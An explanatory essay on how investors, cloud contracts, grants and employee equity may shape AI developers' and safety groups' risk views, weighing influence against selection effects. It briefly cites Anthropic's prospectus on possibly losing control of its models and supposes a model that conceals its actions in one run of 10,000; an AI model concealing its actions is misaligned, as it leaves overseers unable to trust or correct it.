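# How funding and ownership shape the risk views of AI organisations

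## Who pays for AI development, who controls it, and what counts as a risk view

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the nonprofits and university groups that study its dangers, depend on money from venture capital firms, parent corporations, chip makers, cloud companies, philanthropists and states. The sums have grown very fast. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $107.3 billion that November through a listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange and a parallel private sale of shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

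AI organisations supply much of what governments and the public know about AI risk, which ranges from fraud and cyberattacks to developers losing control of their own systems. People whose income depends on AI may come to judge its dangers in a way that suits their funders. But many of the same facts could also be explained by people seeking money from funders who already share their views, whether or not they worry about AI.

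A funder is anyone whose money an organisation depends on, whether through an investment, a loan, a grant or a parent company's budget. An organisation's capital structure is its mix of shares, debt, grants and supply contracts, with the rights that go with each.

### How money turns into influence

A share can carry economic rights and voting rights, and a company can separate them. Economic rights entitle the holder to part of the profits, and to part of the price if someone buys the company. Voting rights give the holder a say in who sits on the board and in a few other large decisions, such as a merger. An ordinary share has both, usually with one vote. Founders who want capital without interference sell shares with fewer votes or none. For example, Amazon and Google were due to own 28.4 per cent of Anthropic between them after its listing, all in non-voting stock, as Asianet Newsable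 reported in *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. One special share with no economic rights gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters.

Votes matter mostly because they elect directors. A board hires and dismisses the chief executive, and it can block a large contract or, if it chooses, the release of a product. Investors often bargain for a seat as a condition of putting money in. At Anthropic, though, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, appoints four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*

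OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This structure gives directors legal protection if they forgo some profit for that purpose, and it mostly leaves them to decide how to balance the two.

Nonprofit control means that a body without shareholders has the power to choose a company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation has this power over OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, and can replace directors at any time.

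A nonprofit can have a large financial stake in the company it controls. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, or about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). When OpenAI announced its present structure, Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation, wrote in remarks reported by Fortune (2025) that the better the company does, the more the nonprofit's stake is worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy.

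Some of the largest investments in AI began as convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may later exchange for shares on agreed terms. Until then, the lender has no vote but gains as the company's value rises. Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic this way. Full conversion would give Amazon 23.8 per cent of the company, compared with the 14.7 per cent in the filing of 17 November 2026. Asianet Newsable reported that Amazon had declined to waive an ownership cap that prevents full conversion.

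Notes of this kind also make it hard to tell how badly a company needs money. The Korea Times, in *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), called Anthropic unprofitable, and the company did record a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026. But about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge, which arose because the notes and similar instruments had gained value along with Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and he considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most. Anthropic's cash is a better guide than its net loss to how much it needs its investors. On 30 June 2026 it still held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of the $141 billion it had ever raised.

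OpenAI, by contrast, has to keep going back to investors. It was on course to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information that CNA carried in *OpenAI's cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). In the autumn of 2026 it hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Nairametrics, citing unnamed sources, reported that by 6 November it had about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and a target of $15 to $20 billion for the whole round. A company that must raise money again next year has reason to care what investors think this year, even if they have no board seats and whatever its charter provides.

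Cloud contracts tie AI developers and their investors more closely together. Training and running large models takes enormous computing power, and the companies that rent it out are often the ones that invest. This has happened since at least 2019, when Microsoft gained extensive rights over OpenAI's work in exchange for cloud computing, as Fortune described. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia, together with a commercial partnership with Amazon and new computing capacity from Nvidia. Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft whether or not it uses what it pays for, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Sales through those three companies' cloud platforms also brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's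 revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Dagens PS's *5 oväntade detaljer bakom Anthropics rekordnotering*. Amazon is therefore Anthropic's shareholder, its cloud supplier, one of its main sales channels and a competitor, and it can make its views known in any of those roles without a vote.

An AI company's spending commitments may put pressure on it even if its investors never complain. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic had about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September 2026. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. Fast growth and a large cash reserve reduce the pressure, but fixed costs on this scale still make it expensive to delay a product.

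A contract can also attach large commercial consequences to a judgement about the technology. Under an earlier agreement, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest corporate backer, could have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. In October 2025 the two companies gave the decision to an independent expert panel, and Microsoft secured its licence through 2032, as HotHardware reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

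Nonprofits and academic groups have no shares to sell and depend largely on grants, which give the funder no ownership or votes. Grant-makers influence these groups by choosing what to fund and, a year or two later, whether to renew. The largest philanthropic funders of AI safety work are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, and Schmidt Sciences. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and its biggest funding partner is Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies heavily on the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn.

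The OpenAI Foundation is newer and has far greater assets. It has earmarked $25 billion for medical breakthroughs and "AI resilience", according to McKay in *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*. It gave only about $41 million in 2025, but by December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, according to the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

Employees also have a financial stake, because technology companies pay part of their wages in shares or options. NPR put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion when the company listed. According to Dagens PS, the research firm Sacra estimates that around 2,800 current and former employees may hold vested shares worth at least $1 million, though nobody has verified the individual holdings. These people do not finance Anthropic as Amazon does, but their wealth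 depends on its share price, and some of them write its risk assessments.

### Who finances and who controls the main developers

OpenAI's published ownership percentages date from 28 October 2025, and new shares have since diluted them or will do so. The March 2026 funding round alone amounted to about 14 per cent of the company at its new valuation of $852 billion, so a holder with 26 per cent who bought no new shares would end up with about 22 per cent. It is unclear how much dilution had occurred by the spring, because Microsoft still reported a stake of roughly 27 per cent on 31 March 2026, according to a post on bubbles.town about Microsoft's quarterly filing.

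AI companies have also taken state-linked money from the Gulf. Nairametrics reported that Humain, a Saudi AI company, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, and that this stake was due to become SpaceX stock after xAI and SpaceX merged. It also reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's November funding round. SpaceX has since gone public on terms that concentrated power with Musk, as The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

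| Developer | Who finances it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft (about 27% of shares), OpenAI Foundation (26%), staff and other investors (47%), all at 28 October 2025; Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank announced $110 billion more in February 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the whole board |
| Anthropic | Amazon (14.7%) and Google (13.7%), on the filing of 17 November 2026; staff, other investors and, since 19 November 2026, the public | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes through one share; Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board |
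| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with ten votes each |
| Meta | Its own advertising revenue, public shareholders and lenders | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each |
| xAI | SpaceX and its shareholders, among them Humain ($3 billion, February 2026) | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer; close to a $12 billion funding round in October 2026 | Liang Wenfeng, founder of both |
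| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Alibaba's revenue from online retail and cloud computing | Alibaba's board, most of whose members a partnership of senior managers may nominate |

Founders, managers or a nonprofit, rather than outside investors, control every organisation in the table. If investors could exert influence only through votes, most of those in the middle column would have very little. Any influence they have is more likely to come through supply contracts and the timing of fundraising. Google DeepMind's funder is also its owner, so it cannot switch to another funder.

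### Three forms of a risk view

An organisation's risk view is what it holds about the dangers of AI, and the phrase covers three things that can come apart.

Private belief is what people inside an organisation actually think, including the odds at which they would bet. Strictly speaking, only individuals have beliefs, so a company of 5,300 people has a range of them. The views of the few who decide on a release matter more than the average view.

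A formal risk assessment is a written judgement made under a rule or set procedure. For example, developers test models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results under their own safety rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The risk section of a prospectus also counts, although companies write it for investors and with lawsuits in mind.

A public position is what the organisation tells the world in speeches, essays, interviews and evidence to lawmakers.

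When Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much more reassuring picture of the danger in his speech than the company gave in its prospectus. Before ringing the opening bell on 19 November 2026, he promised that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe and will stay under human control. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that there could be "no assurance" that its safeguards would prove adequate and, on NPR's reading, acknowledged that it might lose control of its own models. Both statements can be sincere, because a company can promise to be careful and still warn that care may fail.

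Readers disagree about what Anthropic's prospectus reveals of Amodei and his colleagues' private expectations. NPR read it as an echo of Amodei's long-standing warnings. Mowshowitz thought it understated what the company believes. In his view, it played the danger down "quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) only briefly, so that Anthropic would sound as much as possible like a normal company. The speech and the prospectus are not enough to establish whether he is right.

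Outsiders can see all of a company's public positions, but only as much of its formal assessments as it publishes. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that Anthropic publishes "at least some version" of its analysis. Outsiders can only infer private beliefs from leaked messages, sworn testimony, anonymous surveys, resignations, or what insiders do with their own shares. This limits what anyone can claim about money's influence on risk views. If a company softens its language after a funding round, its public position has changed, but its leaders may have changed their minds or may think the same as before and have taken legal advice.

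Two questions follow. The first is whether money changes risk views and, if so, whether it changes what people believe or only what they write and say. The second is who is accountable for the risk when funders supply the capital, firms make the decisions and researchers sign the assessments.

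## The case that funders shape risk views

Most people who think that funders shape risk views believe that an organisation dependent on someone else's money will, over a few years, come to hold opinions its funder can tolerate. They think this can happen while everyone involved remains sincere. It would be an influence effect, meaning a change in an organisation's risk view caused by its funder or its own financial stake. Economists and lawyers describe a similar process called regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the process "need not be a corrupt one".

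*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues presented at the 2024 AIES conference on AI and ethics, quotes many of these claims from people who hold them. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with people who worked or had worked for the US Congress, five with academics and researchers, six with American think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, and four with think tanks in the European Union and the United Kingdom. They did not approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

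Interviewees saw a table of ways industry might influence policy and picked the most important. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (mostly lobbying) in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. Policymakers' deference to people with technical or social standing came up in 7, as did influence through the media. The counts show which kinds of influence well-placed outsiders recognised from a list. They also concern influence on government policy, which a company can have without changing its own views. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy.

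### Choice, control and dependence

A funder can shift opinion in a field without changing anybody's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". A company might endow a professorship, buy a researcher out of teaching, or offer a seat on an advisory board. The recipient's views stay the same, but she now has more staff and a better platform, while a colleague whose views suit the company less moves to another subject.

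When funders and recipients choose each other for views they already hold (a selection effect), the funding influences the field without changing any recipient's views. Comparing recipients' papers from before and after a grant would show no change, so the evidence has to come from the whole field, including the applicants whom funders turned down.

Venture capitalists also choose which companies to fund, but they don't always back those that share their views on risk. Adekoya (2025) reviewed the investments of four large American venture firms. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has dismissed AI safety regulation as a "negative, risk-aversion frame". Yet his firm and Sequoia Capital invested $1 billion in Safe Superintelligence, whose stated mission is to build superhuman AI safely.

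Investors' formal control is easier to describe than to observe in use. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz sits on the boards of four AI start-ups, including the French developer Mistral, and a director can vote against a delay or press for a new chief executive. If investors used these powers over safety, there would be datable evidence, such as a policy change soon after a director joined or minutes recording the vote, and quite possibly executives who complied without being persuaded. Adekoya reports no such case and concedes that the evidence for profit outweighing safety comes from public statements and lobbying, not internal data. Boardroom pressure is a more plausible worry at smaller companies than at OpenAI or Anthropic, where outside investors don't choose most of the directors.

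A group that wants its grant renewed, or that borrows computing power from a cloud company, can guess what would annoy the provider and leave it out without being told to. Most universities lack the computing power needed for research on large models, and a think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that this favours "research that would be useful to the player that has that infrastructure". The Grey Hoodie paper of 2021 compared the technology industry's support for academics with the tobacco industry's. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has described self-censorship among philanthropic grantees.

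Self-censorship doesn't change what people privately believe, so people who censor themselves to please funders should express different levels of worry in anonymous surveys than under their own names. They should also speak more freely once the funding ends. In public they could either understate or overstate their worry, since some funders want to hear that AI is dangerous.

### Self-serving judgement

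Money may also change what people believe. People who would gain from a conclusion tend to find the evidence for it more convincing, usually without noticing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They were writing about auditors, who check the accounts of the companies that pay them. Safety staff at an AI developer are in a similar position because they assess their own employer's models.

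Much of the experimental evidence comes from studies of one imaginary lawsuit. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of these studies, in which pairs of people read the same file about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The experimenters randomly assigned one person in each pair to play the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and the other to play the defendant. Both then guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as the defendants'. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the information, and found that it caused negotiations to fail.

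In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the case again with 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards their course grades. Each student had 27 pages to read, and each pair had half an hour to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. In the 26 control pairs, the plaintiff's guess at the judge's award exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, more than two-thirds of the $30,560 the judge had awarded. Thirty-five per cent of these pairs failed to settle.

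The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their average gap was $4,676, and only 4 per cent failed to settle. In earlier work the researchers had only told people about the bias, which had no effect. Those participants expected the bias in their opponents but thought they were immune to it themselves.

More information may not reduce bias either. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that background information about a simulated labour dispute made negotiators' judgements of fairness more biased. If the same holds for AI risk, where there is a lot to read but very little that settles the question, careful study won't protect people from bias.

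Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five cases at the edge of what accounting rules allow (nine auditors later withdrew their answers). Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering an investment in it. Auditors assigned to the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those assigned to the investor. The first group also valued the disputed items more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

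Two further experiments by the same researchers separated public statements from private belief. In each, 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four, made up of a company's buyer, its seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients openly. They then privately gave the experimenters a valuation, and earned a cash bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

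In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some shared in the client's gains, and some depended on further business that the client could award at the end. The pay scheme made no significant difference to private valuations, and even agents with nothing to gain came to believe their own side of the argument. Pay did change how agents treated their clients. Those who hoped for further business endorsed the client's figure outright only 17 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for the other agents, and two-thirds of the revisions they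 suggested made the client's position more extreme, in an attempt to please the client. In the last experiment, all agents received flat pay, and whether they got to know the client or never met made no significant difference to their bias.

This result supports the case against funders by suggesting that working for someone changes what a person privately believes, and that a fixed salary doesn't keep them neutral. It also weakens the case, because it gives no support to the idea that a larger financial stake produces a larger bias. However, payments of a few dollars could hardly show how shares worth millions affect belief.

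These experiments assigned sides at random, so earlier opinions can't explain the difference. Being given a side clearly influences private judgement, but it is much harder to say how large this influence is inside an organisation. Experience doesn't seem to remove it, since Babcock and Loewenstein found biased ideas of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Research publicised by Carnegie Mellon University also found motivated bias among doctors and financial planners when they judged rules on conflicts of interest. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law article on settling civil cases, describes the nearest parallel to an AI risk assessment. Psychologists given identical facts scored criminal defendants as more dangerous if they believed the prosecution had hired them.

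On the other hand, the auditors differed by only eight percentage points, and they judged hypothetical cases alone. An AI developer's staff have colleagues who disagree, outside evaluators, and models that sometimes fail in public. Such a group might correct its members' bias or, since they all have the same employer, reinforce it. Laboratory experiments also make it obvious which answer helps a participant's side, because a seller always wants a high price. The incentive is less obvious for an employee of an AI developer, who might gain from believing either that the technology is safe enough to sell or that it is dangerous enough to need careful people like her.

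Self-serving judgement, unlike self-censorship, would change staff's private views along with their public ones. It would also lead them to read test results differently from people with no stake in the developer. A company could test for it with the exercise that worked for Babcock and colleagues, by having staff list the weaknesses in their argument that a model is safe before they estimate the danger. A large shift in their estimates would suggest that their earlier judgement was self-serving.

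### Hiring, departures and the choice of topic

The average view of risk within an organisation can change because its staff change, even if no individual changes their mind. As a company grows richer, it attracts applicants who want the salary and shares, and the employees who worry most about its products may leave. To detect this, a researcher would need to record the same people's views at several dates, as well as the views of those who join and leave.

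Wei and colleagues offer only anecdotes here. An AI ethics researcher recalled standing with a group of people at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, who were all very critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many had ever had a tie to DeepMind, and a large share had. Ties to industry are evidently common and don't silence everyone. Two interviewees thought movement between government and companies was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to grow once governments began to regulate AI.

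The last channel is influence over which dangers people discuss at all. The same ethics researcher thought that a disproportionate focus on text and image generation let military, police and surveillance uses go unnoticed. Others worried that voluntary schemes such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the agenda for regulation before any legislature had started. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that deskilling and addiction are overlooked AI risks, claims more broadly that the corporations that dominate generative AI have gained power over how everybody understands its safety.

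An organisation influenced by its funders could be honest about every risk it lists, so the evidence of influence would be in the risks it leaves out. Harms that follow from how a company earns its money, such as users' dependence on a chatbot, would get less testing than they deserve. This would be hard to prove, because people disagree about how much testing such harms deserve, and for reasons unrelated to money.

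### Do companies play danger down or up?

Adekoya expects commercial money to make companies play down danger. Investors want growth and market share, and talk of danger invites delay and regulation. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would secure weak rules or none. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less keen in private. Adekoya reports that leaders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI have since formed a political action committee, Leading the Future, to oppose restrictive AI laws. Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's prospectus understated the danger also fits Adekoya's expectation.

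Other critics expect the reverse, that companies exaggerate extreme danger because doing so is profitable. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, became one of the most vocal proponents of the view that AI companies spread fear to capture regulators. The reasoning goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established companies welcome strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep newcomers out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how such capture could happen with AI, when lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own.

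Some critics argue that warnings about AI are also a way to advertise it to investors, because a technology that might end the world sounds worth investing in. Others think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI products already do. Critics on the left made these arguments popular, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later made similar ones.

In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the claim that talk of extinction serves technology companies. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and all nine had done very well since the release of ChatGPT. Lovely reasoned that if the claim were true, their leaders should be the keenest promoters of such talk. He reviewed their statements and found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a big technology company to state explicitly that AI threatened human existence.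 Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had perhaps gained more from the boom than anyone, compared AI to a microwave oven.

There were partial exceptions, such as Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk. But Lovely's behind-the-scenes evidence supports the same conclusion as the public statements. According to a book by Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

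This is good evidence against an industry-wide scheme, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which, unlike Microsoft, once had to attract staff and capital with almost nothing to sell. Lovely himself thinks OpenAI has benefited most from hype, though he guesses that its chief executive, Sam Altman, believed his own warnings in 2015. An employee of a leading AI company told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine.

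The regulatory version of the argument also has problems. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them, an economist, doubted that legal barriers to entry matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies that allege regulatory capture when the allegation serves their interests, and give Andreessen Horowitz as an example.

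Someone who accepts both predictions can explain either change in a company's language after a funding round. They can say that the company softened its language because its investors wanted calm, or that it hardened its language as advertising. But evidence supports a theory only if the theory made that evidence more likely than its rivals did. Suppose this theory makes softening and hardening equally likely. A rival theory, on which funding is irrelevant and companies' language drifts at random, also gives each outcome a probability of one half. Neither outcome is then a reason to move towards either theory.

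To test whether funding shapes risk views, people need to specify beforehand which way they expect it to push those views, and under what conditions. Those who suspect that warnings are meant to distract should expect a company to warn loudly about future catastrophe and say almost nothing about present harm in the same month. Those who suspect that a company wants regulatory advantage should expect it to favour rules that its smaller rivals can't afford and to resist rules that would mostly bind itself. Those who suspect a fundraising motive should expect alarm while a company needs attention, and reassurance once it has customers and lawmakers to worry about.

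One reader who replied to Lovely suggested that Altman talked up the danger while he sought support for OpenAI and dropped the subject when caution began to cost money. The account fits, but the reader already knew what had happened. A fairer test would be to predict a company's behaviour in advance. Anthropic is new to the stock market, so anyone who holds the fundraising theory can still write down how its warnings should change during its first years as a public company.

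## The case that beliefs come first and attract the money

Another way to test the fundraising theory is to look at what founders said before they had a company to fund. Several people who went on to run or finance AI developers had called the technology dangerous years earlier. People who think belief comes first see this as the usual order. Someone becomes worried about AI, or decides that the worry is silly, and then looks for colleagues and money among people who agree. Funders and recipients would then agree because they chose each other for views they already held.

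### What founders and funders said beforehand

Shane Legg gave a talk in London on 31 October 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) reports that Legg predicted on his last slide that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AI, and the promising ones would get access to supercomputers. He also predicted there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", meaning no worked-out way to make a superhuman system safe for people.

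In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He already had a financial interest in start-ups, because he ran Y Combinator, which invests in them. Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* that Altman told an audience that June that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He had also just invested in a company that worked on AI safety.

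Elon Musk told students at MIT in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). In a fuller text from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, he also leaned towards national and perhaps international regulation. By August 2015 he had given $10 million for research on AI risks (GiveWell, 2015, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*).

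But Musk already had a stake in AI companies by then. That June, Weiss (2014) reported in *Elon Musk* that Musk had invested in DeepMind, before Google bought it, and in another AI company, Vicarious. Musk said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology, not make a return. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 he told a jury that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's founding to a quarrel with Google's Larry Page, who he says called him "specieist". That testimony is weaker evidence than the MIT speech because he gave it more than ten years later, in his own lawsuit against OpenAI.

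Jaan Tallinn was worried about AI a decade before he invested in Anthropic in 2021. In an edited record of a phone call on 10 May 2011, he put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi with him in Copenhagen that summer. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as heart disease or cancer. Price told the University of Cambridge that Tallinn felt this way "in his pessimistic moments".

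In Tallinn's case the recipient influenced the funder. He said on the call that the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first brought the problem to his attention. The institute told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, found nobody, and become a donor. The institute had an obvious interest in telling GiveWell this story, but Tallinn's own account fits it.

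Dario Amodei, who was on the same call, was more doubtful. When Tallinn compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there "may or may not be a bomb", and that the actions people associated with defusing it might set it off. He thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what happened. Five years later he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he discussed with Conn (2016) in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*. By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) described him as concerned about AI risk. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) includes a paper on teaching AI systems from human preferences, which he wrote with Legg and with Tom Brown, who later co-founded Anthropic with him.

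Amodei expressed concern about AI before he left OpenAI in 2020, so Anthropic's money can't explain it. However, by 2017 he was being paid by OpenAI, whose founders had been warning about AI for years. He may have become more concerned because of the evidence, his colleagues or his employer, and these documents don't show which.

The early record is less helpful on Yann LeCun, the most prominent sceptic. He joined Facebook in 2013, and his best-known dismissals of existential risk came later, so they can't show that his view preceded the job. He left Meta in 2025 without publicly changing his mind, which suggests that his scepticism didn't depend on his salary there, although he now has his own start-up to finance.

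This record makes it hard to believe that Legg, Altman or Tallinn invented a fear of AI to sell a product. They also had little to gain from expressing it. Legg told Time that many people had found talk of imminent AGI and its risks "completely bonkers". As late as 2016, Conn heard researchers at White House events insist that talks should cover only short-term issues. According to GiveWell, the two main institutes working on the danger each had a budget of about $1 million a year in 2015.

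But an early statement shows only how a belief began. Money might still have sustained it, or stopped it from changing when the evidence did. These founders also had to believe that they should build the dangerous technology themselves, and their fortunes depend much more on that belief.

There is some evidence that the second belief came early too. In a 2009 blog post, Legg argued for backing several competing AGI teams and making the leading design safe once it showed serious progress. Altman emailed Musk on 25 May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google had better do it first. The email was private, so it wasn't meant to win over the public, but Musk would soon help to fund OpenAI.

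### How mutual choice makes funders and recipients agree

Suppose 50 research groups are worried about AI, 50 are not, and no group ever changes its view. There are two funders, one worried and one unworried. Each group applies to one funder, usually the one it expects to get on with. Say the worried funder gets applications from 40 worried groups and 10 unworried ones, and the unworried funder gets the reverse.

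The applicants' choices alone mean that 80 per cent of each funder's applicants agree with it. Suppose each funder then accepts half of the applicants who share its view and a fifth of those who don't, perhaps because it finds their proposals less convincing. Each funder then supports 20 groups that agree with it and 2 that disagree, so 91 per cent of its recipients share its view. Someone who surveyed the recipients afterwards might easily conclude that the funders had bought the recipients' opinions.

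Companies choose their staff in a similar way. Legg told Time that he often talked to people about how soon AGI could arrive and the risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". He wanted people who were comfortable thinking about these questions. This would have made DeepMind's staff more alike in outlook from the start.

Recipients can also impose conditions on funders. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, when Google bought DeepMind for $400 million, DeepMind made Google promise to set up an AI ethics board. This shows that DeepMind cared about the risk before it had Google's money, but DeepMind may not have stayed independent, since a company has less bargaining power after a sale.

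Selection may also explain why people who run AI companies tend to be hopeful as well as worried. Someone who thinks the danger is large and insoluble is unlikely to start or join an AI company. Legg told Time in 2023 that there was a 70 per cent chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended. A critic could attribute that optimism to influence, since it is a comforting belief for someone whose employer is building the technology. But optimists like Legg were also more likely to found a company like DeepMind, so the figure is weak evidence for either explanation.

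### When safety also sells

If making AI safe also makes it profitable, a company has less reason to change its beliefs to protect its revenue. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argued in late 2025 that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. For example, a bank that lets a model handle customer records has good reason to pay for one that follows instructions and behaves predictably. On this view, Anthropic's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI.

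Amodei's company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when he made this case, so he had a motive to reassure investors. But he already held part of this view in the 2017 conversation, when he said that the research most valuable for AI safety was also of substantial value for solving present-day problems.

The argument fails when safety requires a delay or lost sales. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model conceals its actions in one run out of 10,000. Customers would probably never notice, the fix would take three months, and a competitor plans to release a similar model next week. The bank's preference for a controllable model gives the developer hardly any commercial reason to wait.

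Customers pay mainly for protection against visible failures that would cost them money. Most victims of a catastrophe would have bought nothing from the company responsible. A customer may also want a model that does whatever it is told, even when that harms others. Amodei's argument is therefore a good reason to expect companies to work on everyday reliability, but it gives little reason to expect them to guard against rare disasters. Safety decisions that cost a company sales are better evidence of its priorities than those that also pleased its customers.

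### Why a motive doesn't make a claim false

A speaker's financial motive can't refute what the speaker said, though people often treat it as if it did. A locksmith may stand to gain from saying that a lock is broken, and the lock may still be broken. Likewise, the truth of a claim about AI depends on facts about AI, whoever pays the person making it.

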